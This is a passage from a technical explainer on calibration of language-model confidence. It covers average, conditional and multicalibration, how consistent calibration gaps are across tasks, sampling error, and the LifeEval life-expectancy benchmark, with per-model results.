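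The medical literature has a similar ordering with one extra level. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* lists strong, moderate, weak and mean calibration, each of which implies the next. Strong calibration corresponds to per-input calibration, and moderate calibration is conditional calibration. Weak calibration requires that the average prediction is correct and that predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious overall. Van Calster and colleagues measure the second requirement with a calibration slope, whose target value is 1. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

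### Why the implications do not run backwards

Average calibration does not imply conditional calibration. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on half of its answers and 0.5 on the other half, and 70 percent of the answers in each half are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the gap between them is zero. But confidence is 0.2 too high in the first half and 0.2 too low in the second, so the ECE is 0.2.

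A proof in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a more extreme example. A model gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, but its answers are right 75 percent of the time when the score is 0.25 and only 25 percent of the time when it is 0.75. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap between them is again zero, but the calibration error is 0.5. Anyone who trusted the higher scores would mostly pick wrong answers.

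Conditional calibration does not imply per-input calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, and half the questions are about history and half about law. It gets 90 percent of the history questions right and 50 percent of the law questions. Overall, 70 percent of its answers are correct, so the model is conditionally calibrated and its ECE is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 0.2 in history and overconfident by 0.2 in law, so a lawyer who asks it only about law gets answers with a confidence of 0.7 that are right half the time. Average calibration also depends on the mix of questions. With three history questions for every law question, accuracy rises to 0.8 and the model is underconfident by 0.1 on average, although neither the model nor its confidence has changed.

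*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives another example. A model could be systematically underconfident on questions about US state capitals, overconfident on requests for academic citations in functional analysis, and still perfectly calibrated over both together. The groups can also be languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while the multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language tested.

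### A large gap proves miscalibration

The gap on a set is the weighted sum of the differences in its bins, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |conf(B) − acc(B)| ≥ |Σ (|B|/n) · (conf(B) − acc(B))| = |calibration gap|.

Afrin and Shihab prove a version without bins. They define calibration error as the expected absolute difference between a confidence level and the accuracy at that level, and show that

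E|P(z = 1 | c) − c| ≥ |E[z] − E[c]|.

The two sides are equal when the errors at all confidence levels have the same sign, because then none cancel. For example, if a model is overconfident at every level, the gap equals its calibration error.

Because of this bound, a large gap between average confidence and accuracy is enough to show poor calibration, without a reliability diagram. For example, the average stated confidence of LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct exceeded its accuracy by 0.468 on the single-answer questions of Wang and colleagues, so its ECE there is at least 0.468 for any choice of bins. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the same gap also implies a capability loss of at least about 0.22, apart from sampling error.

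A small gap between average confidence and accuracy puts no upper limit on the ECE. If a model is right half the time and gives a confidence of 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, its gap is zero but its ECE is 1, the highest possible value.

### The sampling error of a gap

The inequality for ECE holds exactly for the answers in the sample, but a gap measured on a sample can differ from the gap in the population. If a researcher draws n questions independently and grades one answer to each, the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of c − z divided by √n. The Brier score is the mean of (c − z)², so the standard error can be written as

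√((Brier score − gap²)/n).

For 100 questions with a constant confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.21/100), or about 0.046, the same as when 100 answers to one question are used to estimate μ(x) = 0.7. A measured gap of 0.05 is therefore compatible with a true gap of zero. In the quiz, the standard error is about 0.15, three times the measured gap of 0.05. The table lists the figures for larger sets, still with constant confidence and 70 percent accuracy.

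| Questions | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | ±0.090 |
| 400 | 0.023 | ±0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | ±0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | ±0.009 |

Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones reduces the standard error, because c and z then move together and their difference varies less.

Repeating the same questions does not remove all of this error. Suppose a model always gets 70 of the 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong. Ten more runs on the same questions would reproduce the gap exactly, but a fresh sample of 100 questions could easily change it by 0.05. Repeated runs show how stable the gap is on one set of questions, but how well it represents the population depends on the number of different questions.

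A guarantee that relies on fewer assumptions needs more data. Afrin and Shihab turn their inequality into a formal test that rejects a recalibration method when its error on a new task must exceed a chosen limit. The test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, and it covers six methods and two tasks at once. It needs 1,266 graded answers per task to keep the error of each average below 0.05. The usual approximation for a single gap needs only about 323 questions for a 95 percent interval of ±0.05.

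Even so, the gap is much easier to measure than ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, all with confidence close to 0.7, and we sort them into ten bins of ten. The accuracy in each bin will miss 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, and since ECE ignores the direction of these misses, the measured ECE will also be about 0.11. Positive and negative misses cancel in the gap, so its expected value is zero. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and consider it defensible to check only weak calibration on small data sets.

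### Zero gaps on more and more sets

The model with a constant confidence of 0.7 passes when the gap has to be zero only over history and law combined, but fails when it has to be zero in each subject. Each additional set makes the requirement stricter, and each criterion so far corresponds to a particular choice of sets.

| Sets on which the expected gap must be zero | Criterion |
|---|---|
| All inputs together | Average calibration |
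| Each group from a chosen list | Multiaccuracy |
| All answers with the same confidence | Conditional calibration |
| All answers in a group with the same confidence | Multicalibration |
| Each single input | Per-input calibration |

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration can be written with the same notation. For every group G on the list,

- multiaccuracy requires E[z − c | x in G] = 0
- multicalibration requires E[z − c | x in G, c = p] = 0, for every confidence p that occurs in G.

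The groups may overlap, so a question can count as both mathematics and high-school material. Multiaccuracy alone allows errors at different confidence levels to cancel within a group. If the 0.9-and-0.5 model had the same pattern in history and in law, it would be multiaccurate for the two subjects but not multicalibrated. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines ideal calibration as average confidence equal to accuracy within each of a fixed number of bins. This is a practical halfway point between average and conditional calibration.

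Detommaso and colleagues consider an even stricter ideal, an expected gap of zero on every question-answer pair. They point out that learning to meet it is generally impossible without seeing every possible pair.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration as a fairness criterion. In one of their examples, a lender assigns everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but underrate its creditworthy members. Calibration within every possible subgroup would prevent this, but it would essentially require perfect predictions, which can't be learned from a small sample. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration only within sufficiently large groups that a limited computation can identify from the available data, such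 as those defined by a short combination of yes-or-no attributes.

The basic algorithm for multicalibration repeats one simple correction:

1. For every group and every confidence level, compare confidence with accuracy on graded examples.
2. Pick the combination with the largest squared difference, weighted by its share of the examples.
3. Replace the confidence of those examples with their accuracy.
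4. Repeat until all the remaining errors are within the tolerance.

Each correction applies the shift from the beginning of this section to part of the data. It lowers the Brier score on the graded examples by the share of examples it changes times the square of their gap. In the history and law example, the first correction raises the confidence in history to 0.9 and the second lowers it in law to 0.5. Each reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so together they lower it from 0.21 to 0.17. The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² iterations for a version that rounds the confidences to a grid.

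The number of groups is not the main cost in data. The number of examples that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows with

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 10,000 only doubles this bound, while halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups unless their structure allows a faster method.

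### Multicalibration applied to language models

Prompts to a language model don't come sorted into groups, so Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. They started from P(True) scores, tested four models and measured the squared calibration error within 16 MMLU topics. Their results, averaged with equal weight for each topic, are as follows.

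| Method | Uses groups | Squared error within topics |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No | 0.091 |
| Replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin | No | 0.032 |
| Rescaling all scores with one two-parameter curve | No | 0.027 |
| Regression for multiaccuracy | Yes | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.041 |
| Multicalibration with safeguards against overfitting | Yes | 0.023 |

The last method beat the simple rescaling in all 16 topics, so the groups seem to help. But most of the improvement over the raw scores came from the rescaling, which fits a two-parameter curve and uses no groups. Basic multicalibration did worse than the rescaling because it estimates accuracy on small slices of data and partly fits their noise.

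Grouping answers by topic can miss calibration errors that a better choice of groups reveals. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first multicalibrated its confidence by topic. Among MMLU answers on computer security with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was then 76.1 percent, close to the accuracy of 74.7 percent. They then split these answers by whether the reasoning considered several plausible options. When it did, average confidence was 75.6 percent but accuracy was 50.0 percent. For the other 53 answers, average confidence was 76.4 percent and accuracy was 90.6 percent.

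The published percentages imply that the first group had 34 answers. A gap of 26 points on 34 answers is about three standard errors, which would be unusual by chance, but the researchers chose this case as an illustration. Their results on whole data sets are stronger evidence. Adding groups based on the reasoning to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on unseen questions by 4.5 percent (PopQA) to 15.0 percent (MMLU-Pro). On three of the four question sets, the reasoning groups alone scored better than the topic groups alone.

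Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups to this kind of step-by-step algorithm can lower the Brier score only if the added groups carry information about the remaining errors, and even then the score may not improve.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges can favor longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers from their own model family, and each bias corresponds to miscalibration on an identifiable group of comparisons. The algorithm works from a numerical representation of the text, which may not record who wrote an answer. A theorem in the paper shows that if the algorithm also receives the group label, the remaining bias on that group depends only on the tolerance and the group's size. Without the label, a bias can persist even in a judge that is perfectly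 calibrated overall.

### Is average calibration enough?

Calibration on average is enough for some purposes. A company that runs 10,000 questions through a model can estimate the number of wrong answers by adding up 1 − c, where c is the model's confidence in each answer. The total is correct whenever the model's average confidence on those questions equals its accuracy, even if every individual confidence is off.

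Errors in the average can also cause harm that measures of discrimination don't detect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2 million British patients that compared two models of cardiovascular risk. The models had nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were given at a predicted risk of 20 percent or more, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

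Average calibration is not enough for deciding which answers to accept. Suppose a user gains 1 by accepting a correct answer, loses 4 by accepting a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting an answer. Accepting answers with accuracy p then gains p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. If the model is conditionally calibrated, a user who accepts answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more cannot lose on average. With the 0.9-and-0.5 model, the same user accepts the half with confidence 0.9, of which only 70 percent are correct, and loses 0.5 per accepted answer even though the gap is zero. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) prove in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that conditional calibration guarantees decisions that do no harm in this sense.

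They recommend it as the practical target for medical models. In their view, per-input calibration is desirable for decisions about individuals but unrealistic, and pursuing it encourages needlessly complex models. This is reasonable when a model's users resemble the population used to check it. The lawyer in the earlier example does not resemble that population, and for her the 0.7 is wrong by 0.2 on average even though the model is conditionally calibrated. She needs at least a zero gap on law questions, which can be checked with a few hundred graded answers.

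## What a consistent gap across tasks can and cannot show

A researcher can measure the calibration gap separately on each task, such as law questions, arithmetic and programming. If the gap is about the same on every task, the model's confidence may seem reliable, even when the gap is large. Gap consistency does not seem to be an established test of language models under that name, but it follows from the definition of the gap, and researchers in medicine, psychology and image recognition have used closely related tests.

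### Small gaps and predictable gaps

For K tasks with gaps g₁ to g_K, three numbers describe the result:

- mean gap ḡ = (1/K) Σ g_k
- spread s = √(Σ (g_k − ḡ)² / (K − 1)), the standard deviation of the gaps
- largest absolute gap = the largest |g_k|

Gap consistency is high when the spread is low. The table compares a steady model and an uneven one on three tasks.

| | Steady: confidence | Steady: accuracy | Steady: gap | Uneven: confidence | Uneven: accuracy | Uneven: gap |
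|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Task 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

The steady model has a mean gap of 0.15, a spread of 0 and a largest absolute gap of 0.15. The uneven model has a mean gap of 0, a spread of 0.30 and a largest absolute gap of 0.30. The uneven model looks better on the mean gap alone because its positive and negative gaps cancel.

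Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence brings the steady model's gap to zero on all three tasks, but no single constant does this for the uneven model. If the uneven model gives 0.60 to every answer, a more elaborate rule that uses only the confidence also fails, because it must turn 0.60 into the same number on every task. Correcting the uneven model requires knowing which task a question comes from.

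The Brier score gives the same result in general. Subtracting a constant δ from every confidence changes the Brier score on task k by δ² − 2δg_k. Averaged over the tasks, the change is δ² − 2δḡ, which is lowest at δ = ḡ. The best constant therefore removes the mean gap but does not change the spread of gaps across tasks.

The correction removes the whole gap only if the corrected confidences stay between 0 and 1. Suppose half the answers on a task have a confidence of 0.95, the other half have 0.05, and accuracy is 0.35. Average confidence is 0.50, so the gap is +0.15. Subtracting 0.15 from each confidence would turn 0.05 into -0.10. If we replace that with 0, average confidence is 0.40 and a gap of +0.05 remains.

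"Reliable" can mean that the gap is small or that it is predictable. The largest absolute gap matters most to someone who uses the model's confidence without correcting it, whereas a user who can correct it beforehand needs gaps that vary little across tasks. Psychologists make the same distinction about people. *Metacognition and self-concept*, a study of first-grade children, reviews evidence that some people are systematically more overconfident than others across different tests, and it describes their self-confidence as reliable but not very accurate.

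Medical researchers have found real cases that resemble the uneven model. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* examines the consistency of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, using 12 studies with 10,014 patients. Overall, the ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.02, almost perfect. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* reports that calibration for a thrombosis model and a breast cancer model was excellent on average but varied widely between populations, unless researchers adjusted the overall risk level for each population. That adjustment raised the cancer model's probability of performing well in a new population from 0.22 to 0.67. For the thrombosis model, the probability was only 0.03 even with the adjustment, so adjusting the overall risk level is not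 always enough.

Studies of language models often report gaps by task, but not always in a form that shows whether the gaps are consistent. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) defines a task-level gap as the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, so differences of +0.15 and −0.15 both count as a gap of 0.15, although they need opposite corrections. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) keeps the sign of the difference.

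### Estimating accuracy from a stable gap

A stable gap would let someone estimate a model's accuracy on a new task without grading any answers. If the gap is always +0.15 and the model's average confidence on the new task is 0.80, its accuracy there should be 0.65.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this idea on image classifiers. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) writes the simplest version of their method as an equation:

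estimated new accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Rearranging the terms shows that the error in this estimate equals the amount by which the gap has changed, so the experiment also directly measures how consistent the gap is.

Guillory and colleagues took 12 neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on six other sets of images, including sketches and video frames. Using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy gave a mean error of about 0.09, which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy on the new images. Assuming a constant gap reduced the error only to 0.072, so the gap typically changed by almost as much as its own size.

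The method failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its creators chose because they fool classifiers. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy gave an error of 0.476, and assuming the same gap between the two as on ordinary photographs only reduced the error to 0.474.

No method that uses only ungraded answers can rule out such a failure. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two possible new tasks that have identical inputs and scores but accuracies of 0.25 and 0.75. Any correction must output the same confidence for both tasks, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them. A record of consistent gaps on earlier tasks is useful only if there is reason to think the new task resembles them.

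### Why the gap varies with accuracy

Suppose a model's average confidence on a task follows a straight line in its accuracy:

average confidence = α + β × accuracy

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = α − (1 − β) × accuracy.

If accuracy differs between tasks, the gap is constant only when β = 1, which means average confidence rises by 0.1 whenever accuracy rises by 0.1. The gap is zero on every task only if α = 0 as well.

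With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, average confidence reacts too weakly to accuracy:

| Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.870 | −0.030 |
| 0.70 | 0.810 | +0.110 |
| 0.65 | 0.795 | +0.145 |
| 0.60 | 0.780 | +0.180 |
| 0.40 | 0.720 | +0.320 |

The model is slightly underconfident on the easiest task and badly overconfident on the hardest, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The gap crosses zero at an accuracy of α/(1 − β), here about 0.86. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as not sensitive enough to task difficulty, which corresponds to β < 1.

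If a model's average confidence is the same on every task, β is 0 and the gap falls by as much as accuracy rises. The uneven model is an example, with α = 0.6. β can also be negative. In Wang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, a line through the points for questions with one correct answer and questions with six has a slope of about −1.1 for agreement and −0.2 for stated confidence.

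A gap that varies can still be predictable if the line is known. Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (average confidence − α)/β.

In the example, average confidence drops by only 0.15 between the easiest task and the hardest. Dividing by β = 0.3 gives the correct drop in accuracy, 0.50. Someone who assumed a constant gap would expect accuracy to drop by only 0.15, from 0.90 to 0.75.

Guillory and colleagues tried a version of this. For each network, they used artificially corrupted images to learn how much accuracy falls when average confidence falls by a given amount, then applied this linear relation to the six natural sets. The mean error fell from 0.072 to 0.050. On ImageNet-A the error was still 0.388, so the relation learned on corrupted images did not hold for photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

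Dividing by a small β also magnifies errors. At β = 0.3, an error of 0.01 in average confidence becomes an error of 0.033 in estimated accuracy. At β = 0, average confidence contains no information about accuracy on the task.

### Equal gaps can hide different calibration

We can infer little about individual confidence levels even from a gap of exactly zero on every task. Afrin and Shihab prove this in their Proposition 4 with a source task and two target tasks. One of the targets, Target B, is the example from the previous section in which the higher score goes with the lower accuracy.

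| Task | Accuracy at score 0.25 | Accuracy at score 0.75 | Gap | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Target A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Target B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The proposition is about the difference in accuracy between the source and each target, which is zero for both targets. But average confidence is also 0.5 on every task, so the same construction applies to gap consistency. The mean gap, the spread and the largest absolute gap are all zero, so none of them distinguishes target A from target B.

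The construction is deliberately extreme, and a complete reversal between tasks is probably rare. A milder failure is common, in which confidence hardly varies within a task or varies without following correctness. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of models that operate robots, illustrates this with a control that replaces every confidence on a set of tasks with the average for that set. This removes all information about individual attempts but leaves the gap unchanged, so no measure based only on gaps can detect the loss.

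Some deployed language models come close to this control. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 percent, and its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0 percent, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, and three of the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, were more confident when they were wrong. The study shows that a model can have a characteristic level of confidence that doesn't help in choosing between its answers, but it covers a single unusual task and doesn't show how these models behave elsewhere.

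Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose a stricter kind of consistency that avoids the problem in Proposition 4. They compare accuracy at each confidence level across settings, such as hospitals. If 85 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95 percent are in another, they suspect that the model relies on something specific to a hospital, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays. They call a model invariant if its accuracy at each confidence level is the same in every setting.

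Wald and colleagues prove that one correction, replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that level, makes an invariant model conditionally calibrated in every setting used for the comparison. The correction doesn't raise the model's mean squared error in any of those settings. They also prove that calibration carries over to new settings, but only for simple linear models with normally distributed data and enough varied settings to learn from.

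An invariant model can have very different gaps on different tasks. Suppose that on every task, answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 80 percent of the time and answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right 30 percent of the time. The gap is +0.1 on a task where every answer has a confidence of 0.9, and +0.3 on a task where every answer has a confidence of 0.6. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.3 corrects the confidence on both tasks, even though their gaps differ. Equal gaps are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a single correction to work at every confidence level.

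Calibration across settings still does not make confidence informative, so Wald and colleagues combine it with a requirement on accuracy.

### The choice of tasks

The line with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3 also shows how the choice of tasks can make a model look consistent. On tasks with accuracies of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the mean gap is 0.145 and the spread is 0.035. If the same model has accuracies of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90 on another set of tasks, the mean gap is still 0.145 but the spread is 0.175. The spread of the gaps equals |1 − β| times the spread of the accuracies, so any model on such a line looks consistent if the tasks are similar enough in difficulty. Reports of a low spread should therefore include the range of accuracies.

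Very easy tasks also produce small, stable gaps, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and so overconfidence cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. A model that gets 95 percent of answers right on each of five tasks can be overconfident by at most 0.05 on any of them, even if it gives every answer a confidence of 1. The steady model could not keep its gap of +0.15 on a task where its accuracy was above 0.85.

The choice of questions within a task also affects the gap. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a study of how people judge probabilities, describes a long-running argument that human overconfidence comes partly from researchers choosing too many tricky questions. When researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. The same objection applies to language model benchmarks whose designers select questions because models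 get them wrong. Several such benchmarks could show similarly large gaps, but this would be weak evidence of a large gap in ordinary use.

### Pooling questions and averaging tasks

There are two ways to combine gaps from several tasks. Pooling puts all the questions together, so a task with more questions counts for more. The mean gap ḡ averages the tasks and gives each the same weight. If task k has n_k of the N questions, then

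pooled gap = Σ (n_k/N) g_k.

Pooling the questions and averaging the task gaps can give very different results. Suppose the model from the α and β example answers 1,000 questions on the task with a gap of −0.03 and 100 on the task with a gap of +0.32. The pooled gap is (−30 + 32)/1,100, or about +0.002, which would suggest that the model is almost perfectly calibrated on average. The average of the two task gaps is +0.145, which would suggest that it is clearly overconfident.

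Both numbers are correct. The pooled gap gives the right total for predicting the number of errors in that collection of 1,100 questions, while the average is more informative about what to expect from another, similar task. Neither shows that the two gaps have opposite signs, so any summary should also include the individual gaps.

The ECE can also miss errors when tasks are pooled, as in the earlier example of history and law. The uneven model's ECE averages 0.2 over its three tasks but falls to zero when tasks of equal size are pooled. Afrin and Shihab warn about this in their results, where several models looked reasonably calibrated in diagrams that combined eight domains but had substantial errors within individual domains.

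### How much of the spread is noise

Measured gaps differ between tasks even when the true gaps are identical. For two tasks with n questions each, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is √2 times that of a single gap. The table gives these standard errors, assuming that confidence is constant within each task and accuracy is 0.7 on both.

| Questions per task | Standard error of the difference | 95 percent interval |
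|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.102 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | 0.065 | ±0.13 |
| 400 | 0.032 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | ±0.04 |

Afrin and Shihab used 40 questions in each domain. At that sample size, a difference of 0.1 between two gaps is within one standard error. They acknowledge that their results for individual pairs of domains are noisy, and they draw conclusions only from many pairs together. Measuring the difference between two particular gaps to within 0.05 takes about 650 questions per task.

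Medical statisticians separate noise from real variation with a random-effects model. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* sets out such a model and applies it to calibration-in-the-large, the medical counterpart of the gap. In terms of gaps, it assumes that

- the measured gap on task k is normally distributed around the true gap, with a variance of σ_k² from sampling
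- the true gaps are normally distributed around their mean, with a variance of τ².

The consistency of the gap depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true gaps across tasks, but the spread of the measured gaps also includes sampling error. Suppose three tasks with 40 questions each have measured gaps of +0.05, +0.15 and +0.25. Their variance is 0.01, and sampling alone would contribute 0.21/40, or about 0.005. We would therefore expect about half of the variance even if the true gaps were all equal. The remainder suggests a τ of about 0.07, though three tasks cannot rule out zero.

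Noise also distorts estimates of β. If chance makes measured accuracy on a task too high, the measured gap is too low by the same amount. This pattern looks like a weak hard-easy effect. Suppose the true β is 1, true accuracies vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, and confidence is constant within each task. With 40 questions per task and an accuracy around 0.7, a straight-line fit of average confidence on measured accuracy would give a slope of about 0.66 on average.

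Asking more questions per task reduces sampling noise but does not make up for having few tasks. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* warns that estimates of the variation between studies are very uncertain with fewer than about ten studies. The same applies to tasks. If true gaps follow a normal distribution and we measure the gap on three tasks without error, the standard deviation we measure is less than half the true value about 22 percent of the time.

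A prediction interval is a more useful summary for someone about to use a model on a new task. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* uses such intervals for models of heart disease and reads them as an indication of how well a model generalizes. For K tasks whose gaps have negligible sampling error, the interval is

ḡ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/K),

where t comes from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

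*Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that, at the confidence value GPT-5.2 used most often, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10 points across three sets of questions. The individual gaps were 6, 10 and 14 points. They look consistent, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, but the 95 percent prediction interval for a fourth set runs from −10 to +30 points, treating the sets as random draws and ignoring sampling error. With 20 sets and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for a new set would run from about +1 to +19. These gaps are at one confidence level, but the calculation is the same for gaps over whole tasks.

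Grading some answers on the new task often takes less work than testing the model on many other tasks. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* estimated accuracy from 1 to 64 graded answers, and the error shrank for every model with more answers. By the usual formula for sampling error, about 25 to 30 graded answers give a mean error of 0.072 when accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.7. This matches the mean error of Guillory and colleagues' constant-gap estimate on natural images, and it does not depend on the new task resembling the old ones.

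## An experiment with known probabilities and graded difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan, Bien and Moore, introduces LifeEval, a test that asks how long people live. Mortality statistics give the probability that each answer is correct. On most question sets, researchers see only whether each answer was right and have to estimate that probability. With LifeEval, they can also make a question harder or easier without changing its subject or format.

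Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on LifeEval and five other question sets, mainly using the confidence the models stated. They set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-o3, which requires a temperature of 1.

### One LifeEval question, step by step

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and minimum age and asks how old the person will be at death. It also gives a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model replies with a guess and its confidence that the guess is within that radius of the true age at death. In an example from the study, an American man has lived at least 25 years and the radius is 5 years. The sample reply is a guess of 78 with a confidence of 0.35.

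For a guess k, a radius r, a minimum age a and a sex s, the probability that the guess is close enough is

p(k, r | a, s) = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) · qᵢ(s), where i runs from k − r to k + r.

Here qᵢ(s) is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies before the next birthday, and Sᵢ(a, s) is the probability that someone who has reached age a also reaches age i. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives these death rates for the United States, together with the number of people out of 100,000 births who are still alive at each age. If l(i) is that number, the sum simplifies to

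p = (l(k − r) − l(k + r + 1)) / l(a).

Of 100,000 boys, 97,963 are alive at 25, 64,379 at 73 and 35,557 at 84. The probability that the man dies between 73 and 83 is therefore (64,379 − 35,557)/97,963 = 0.294. A confidence of 0.35 is too high by 0.056.

The best guess for this man would have been 85, which has a probability of 0.347. The study calls this probability the maximum achievable score and defines difficulty as 1 minus that score, here 0.653. With a guess of 85, a confidence of 0.35 would have been almost right. Overconfidence on LifeEval can therefore come from a poor guess or from a poor estimate of the guess's chance of being right.

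The same calculation for the other radii shows how strongly the radius controls difficulty.

| Radius in years | Probability for a guess of 78 | Best guess | Probability for the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 85 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.294 | 85 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 83 | 0.588 |
| 20 | 0.858 | 77 | 0.860 |

The minimum age matters too. If the man has already reached 80 and the radius is 20, a guess of 88 is almost certain to be close enough.

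The probability p replaces the correctness z in all the formulas. A model at temperature 0 always gives the same guess, but the question is about a randomly chosen person, so the probability of being right can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Michael and colleagues originally planned to grade each guess as right or wrong. Using p instead leaves the expected gap unchanged and removes the sampling error that comes from grading single outcomes.

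These probabilities are exact only relative to the table, which applies the death rates of 2022 to the rest of a person's life. A model that allowed for future medical progress would guess a later age for a young man and could score lower on accuracy, even if its forecast was sensible.

### What the averages hide

On the hardest questions, which used a 1-year radius, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. On the easiest, which used a 20-year radius, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. Between the two radii, true probability rose by 82.4 points and confidence by only 46.3, which corresponds to a β of about 0.56 in the previous section's line.

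The next table gives the results for each model, including the slope from a regression of the gap on difficulty. A slope of 0 means the gap doesn't change with difficulty. For a model whose guesses are close to the best ones, a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | −1.4 | 0.040 | 0.180 |
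| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8 | 54.0 | −4.2 | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2 | 54.4 | +2.8 | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 53.8 | −0.4 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1 | 54.2 | −0.1 | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8 | 53.0 | +26.8 | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7 | 53.3 | +10.4 | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 53.8 | +9.8 | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 54.5 | +5.3 | 0.085 | 0.604 |
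| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 53.5 | +18.5 | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 48.4 | +11.5 | 0.142 | 0.941 |

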